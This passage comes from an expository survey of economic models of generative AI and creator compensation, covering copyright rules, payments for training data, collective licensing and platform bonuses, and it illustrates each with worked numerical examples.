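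Buyers in the model are worse off than before the AI arrived because an AI picture is worth the same to all of them, and the platform charges exactly that. On the stock image site that Goldberg and Lam studied, AI images cost the same as photographs, and buyers probably gained the most. Competition from rival generators could prevent a platform from charging the full value, so AI customers would keep some of that value and payment for data would hurt buyers less.

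For the platform to displace Lou, prompting has to be fairly easy, though it need not be effortless. In the example, this holds until the effort costs a buyer about $3.60 per picture, when an AI picture would sell for only $1.90. If prompting is harder than that, Lou gets some customers back.

How the creators divide the money matters less. If they split it by quality instead of equally, Hana gets $208 more and Lou $208 less, but prices and sales stay the same. Lou's share might not cover his costs, but only if the AI also learned very little from his work.

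In Luo and colleagues' model, only buyers use the AI generator, not the creators Lou and Hana. If creators were paid for training data, giving Lou the generator too would not by itself bring back his customers, since they could make equally good pictures themselves. He would have to add something that some buyers valued above the AI's $5.50. Without payment, a tool that only lowered costs would reduce his sales. If it halved both creators' costs, the platform could keep Lou on the site with 23 sales instead of 50, and he would still only cover his costs. A tool that improved his pictures could help him, but the model doesn't cover that case.

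The hypothetical creators also care only about money. Some of the photographers who withdrew from Unsplash moved to a service that bars AI training, so some contributors in any real group would probably refuse to license their work for training, even for good pay.

### When nobody can negotiate

Lou and Hana deal with a platform that knows exactly whose work it uses. In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2024) calls AI "small" in this kind of situation and "large" when a developer trains on so many works that it can't bargain with each owner. A small model might be a chatbot that answers questions about one television series.

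In one model, a creator decides how good to make a work and a developer decides how good to make its AI. People who buy the AI can sometimes get a substitute for the work without paying the creator. If this happens 20 percent of the time, the creator can charge only 80 percent as much.

With a small model, the creator and the AI developer agree on whatever use of the work gives them the largest joint profit, with or without copyright. Copyright lets the creator refuse, which raises the payment, especially for better work. Suppose leakage is 20 percent and the work is moderately useful for training (γ = 0.5 in Gans's notation). The creator then chooses a quality of 0.35 with copyright and 0.20 without it, compared with an ideal of 0.625. Creators gain from copyright here, and so does the public, because both the work and the AI improve.

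With a large model, copyright stops the training, because developers can't get permission and the penalties are too high to risk. Free training gives a larger total surplus than copyright if

γ > e² / (2 × (1 − e))

where γ measures how much the works help in training and *e* is the average leakage. With leakage of 20 percent, γ needs to be only 0.025. With leakage of 50 percent it has to be 0.25, and with 80 percent it has to be 1.6.

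Free training can take away much of creators' profit even where AI users and the developer gain more than creators lose. Creators' expected profit is (1 − e)² times what it would be under copyright, where e is the leakage rate, so they lose 36 percent of it when leakage is 20 percent and 75 percent when leakage is 50 percent.

Gans therefore proposes a third rule. Developers could train on everything, and creators whose losses from leakage exceeded a threshold could claim their lost profits afterwards. With a very low threshold, creators would have as much reason to make good work as under full copyright, and developers would still have all the data. Developers must be able to afford the damages, and in a later draft Gans adds that calculating them might be expensive.

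An illustrator might also have trouble claiming anything, because harm in the model comes from the AI supplying a substitute for a particular work. If her clients switch to generated pictures that look nothing like hers, she loses income but cannot show any leakage.

The version Gans published in 2026 assumes that negotiation is impossible. He wrote for the Rotman School of Management that the case of large models applies to most generative AI. Shutterstock is a partial exception, because it bargains with developers on behalf of people who could not do so alone.

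### Plentiful and scarce data

Gans compares rules at one point in time. Yang and Zhang add a second period, in which the developer improves its AI using works people made in the first. They find that creators benefit from unpaid use of their work in training when there is plenty of older material, but that it can hurt them when such material is scarce.

Each creator in the model has a skill between 0 and 1, which is the chance that a work they make by hand is a hit. They can work by hand, use the AI or make nothing. Suppose a handmade hit earns $100 and an AI-made hit earns $80, because AI works have weaker copyright protection. Working by hand costs $40 and using the AI costs $10. If the AI has a skill of 0.5 and does half the work, a creator with skill x who uses it has a hit with probability 0.25 + 0.5x.

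In this example, a creator with skill x earns 100x − 40 on average by working by hand and 10 + 40x by using the AI. Creators with skill above 0.83 work by hand, and the rest use the AI. If the developer also pays $15 for each handmade hit it trains on, working by hand earns 115x − 40 and the cutoff falls to 0.67. The share of creators who work by hand doubles, from a sixth to a third.

Paying creators for training data achieves little when the developer already has all the data it needs. In the economic model, the developer only breaks even, so it has to recover the payment from the creators who use its AI, and it may train on less data to save money. Letting it train for free gives creators a better AI, which raises their total income, and also benefits consumers. Yang and Zhang suggest that developers of video generation AI still had all the data they needed in late 2025.

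When AI improves mainly by training on new handmade work, free training can lead too many people to adopt AI, leaving too little new material to improve it later. Paying creators then helps the most skilled ones directly and can help adopters by making the AI better. Whether free training is worse overall depends on how well the law protects AI-made works. If protection is weak, enough people still work by hand, and free training is better. If it is strong, more people adopt AI, and free training slows its improvement and lowers total surplus. A government that cares mainly about AI progress should therefore require higher payments from developers than one that cares mainly about consumers.

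Yang and Zhang do not account for crowding out. They assume that a handmade hit earns the same $100 however many AI works there are. In the 100-creator example, this would mean that total spending always grows as fast as the number of works. Their conclusion that free training benefits creators when data are plentiful is therefore too optimistic for markets like Pixiv, where attention is limited. The conclusion is also about creators' total income, so it can hold even if some non-adopters lose income.

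### Why strong rights may not be enough

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, argue that free training and strong copyright both fail, even if negotiating costs nothing. In their model, creators sell to one AI company, which combines their works to answer users' questions. With free training, creators are paid nothing, so they produce nothing. Strong copyright gets them paid, but the AI's output reaches only half the ideal quality.

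Suppose each unit of quality is worth $10 to the company, and a creator's first unit costs $1 to make, the second $2 and so on. The ideal is 10 units, but the company pays one price for all units and earns the most by offering $5. The creator then makes five units, half the ideal, and the company earns (10 − 5) × 5 = $25.

Farboodi and colleagues also blame overlap between creators. When one photographer sells an AI company a set of wedding photographs, the company learns much of what it could have learned from other wedding photographers' pictures, so those pictures become less valuable. If overlap reduces the value of a unit from $10 to $6, the company pays $3 and gets three units, again half of the new ideal of six. In this simple case, the lack of competing buyers causes the shortfall, and overlap lowers everyone's price. Competition among AI companies for the same works might fix more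 of the problem than stronger rights would.

The loss is largest for original creators, who make only about half the effort they would in the ideal case. People whose work closely follows the crowd come close to their ideal effort, which is small. Farboodi and colleagues conjecture, but have not yet proved, that the drop in original creators' effort will damage the AI over time, because it would learn from increasingly similar works.

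Their proposed remedy is an organisation that licenses works collectively, as music rights societies do. It would charge AI companies a high fixed fee for access and a low fee for volume, and pay each creator

(1 − tax) × usage revenue + weight × originality × production costs

Suppose the tax is 10 percent and the weight is 0.25, and two creators each have costs of $2,000. One makes conventional pictures that earn $5,000 and score 0.1 for originality. After the tax and bonus, this creator receives $4,550, a loss of $450. The other makes unusual pictures that earn $1,000 and score 0.8, and receives $1,300, a gain of $300. If every member had a vote, the conventional majority might abolish the bonus, so Farboodi and colleagues are considering giving original creators more votes. Nobody has yet settled how to measure originality.

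Creators in this model can't sell to the public, which makes training AI on their work without payment look worse than it is. A novelist who isn't paid when an AI trains on her books can still sell them to readers. Farboodi and colleagues plan to add direct sales to the model.

### A bonus for works that AI seldom makes

In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) describes a way for a platform to reward unusual work without measuring originality or detecting AI. The platform pays the same bonus for every work whose sales pass a threshold. This favours works in high demand that AI rarely produces, because each has fewer competitors and so earns more.

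Suppose 1,000 buyers want dog pictures, half of them of common breeds and half of rare ones, and 1,000 creators make one picture each. Half the creators can draw rare breeds by hand. Drawing takes $6 worth of work, and a generator costs nothing but produces a common breed 90 percent of the time. The platform keeps 40 percent of revenue. With Chaimanowong's formulas, a bonus of $3.18 for every picture that earns its maker at least $8.40 has these effects:

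| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Creators who draw by hand | 47 | 172 |
| Pictures of rare breeds | 142 | 255 |
| Maker's earnings from a rare-breed picture, before any bonus | $11.25 | $8.40 |
| Average income per creator, minus costs | $5.25 | $5.58 |
| Platform's revenue after paying creators their share | $3,686 | $3,870 |
| Platform's profit after bonuses | $3,686 | $3,058 |

More people work by hand, buyers find more of what they want, and every creator gains a little. Creators who use AI gain as much as those who don't, because people switch between the two methods until both pay the same. About 83 of the 255 rare-breed pictures are AI-generated, and their creators also receive the bonus.

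But the platform pays $812 in bonuses to earn an extra $184. Chaimanowong proves that bonuses bring in more revenue and argues that they can raise profit too. Here they don't, even though the 40 percent commission is within the range that Chaimanowong gives for large platforms. To profit from the bonuses, the platform would need a much larger commission or a stronger reason to care about the supply of handmade work, such as selling it as training data.

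Chaimanowong also assumes that users must spend effort to steer a generator towards rare breeds. The less effort this takes, the harder it is for a sales threshold to favour handmade work.

### Models without income data

None of these papers uses data on creators' earnings, and no study in this literature compares creators' incomes before and after a payment scheme began. Kneschke's figures cover what the Contributor Fund paid per picture but not whether the same people's ordinary sales rose or fell, so a photographer who received $7 from the fund and lost $200 in sales would look like a beneficiary.

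Luo and colleagues' model predicts that after a marketplace begins to pay for data, the price of creators' works will rise, the weakest sellers will lose the largest share of their sales and creators' total income will still go up. Researchers could test these predictions on a marketplace, but existing payments are probably too small to show the effects. Lou's data payment is more than 14 times his costs, whereas most contributors to Shutterstock's fund would need far more than $7 to stay on a site where they had stopped selling.

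Comparing contributors who opted out with those who stayed in would not show how the payments affect creators, because those with a recognisable style have more reason to opt out. A marketplace could instead start paying in some categories before others, as a stock image site did when it admitted AI images to only part of its catalogue. Researchers would need records of each contributor's sales, data payments and hours, starting before the payments began. The records would also have to include people who later left the marketplace, because those who lost the most may be the first to leave.
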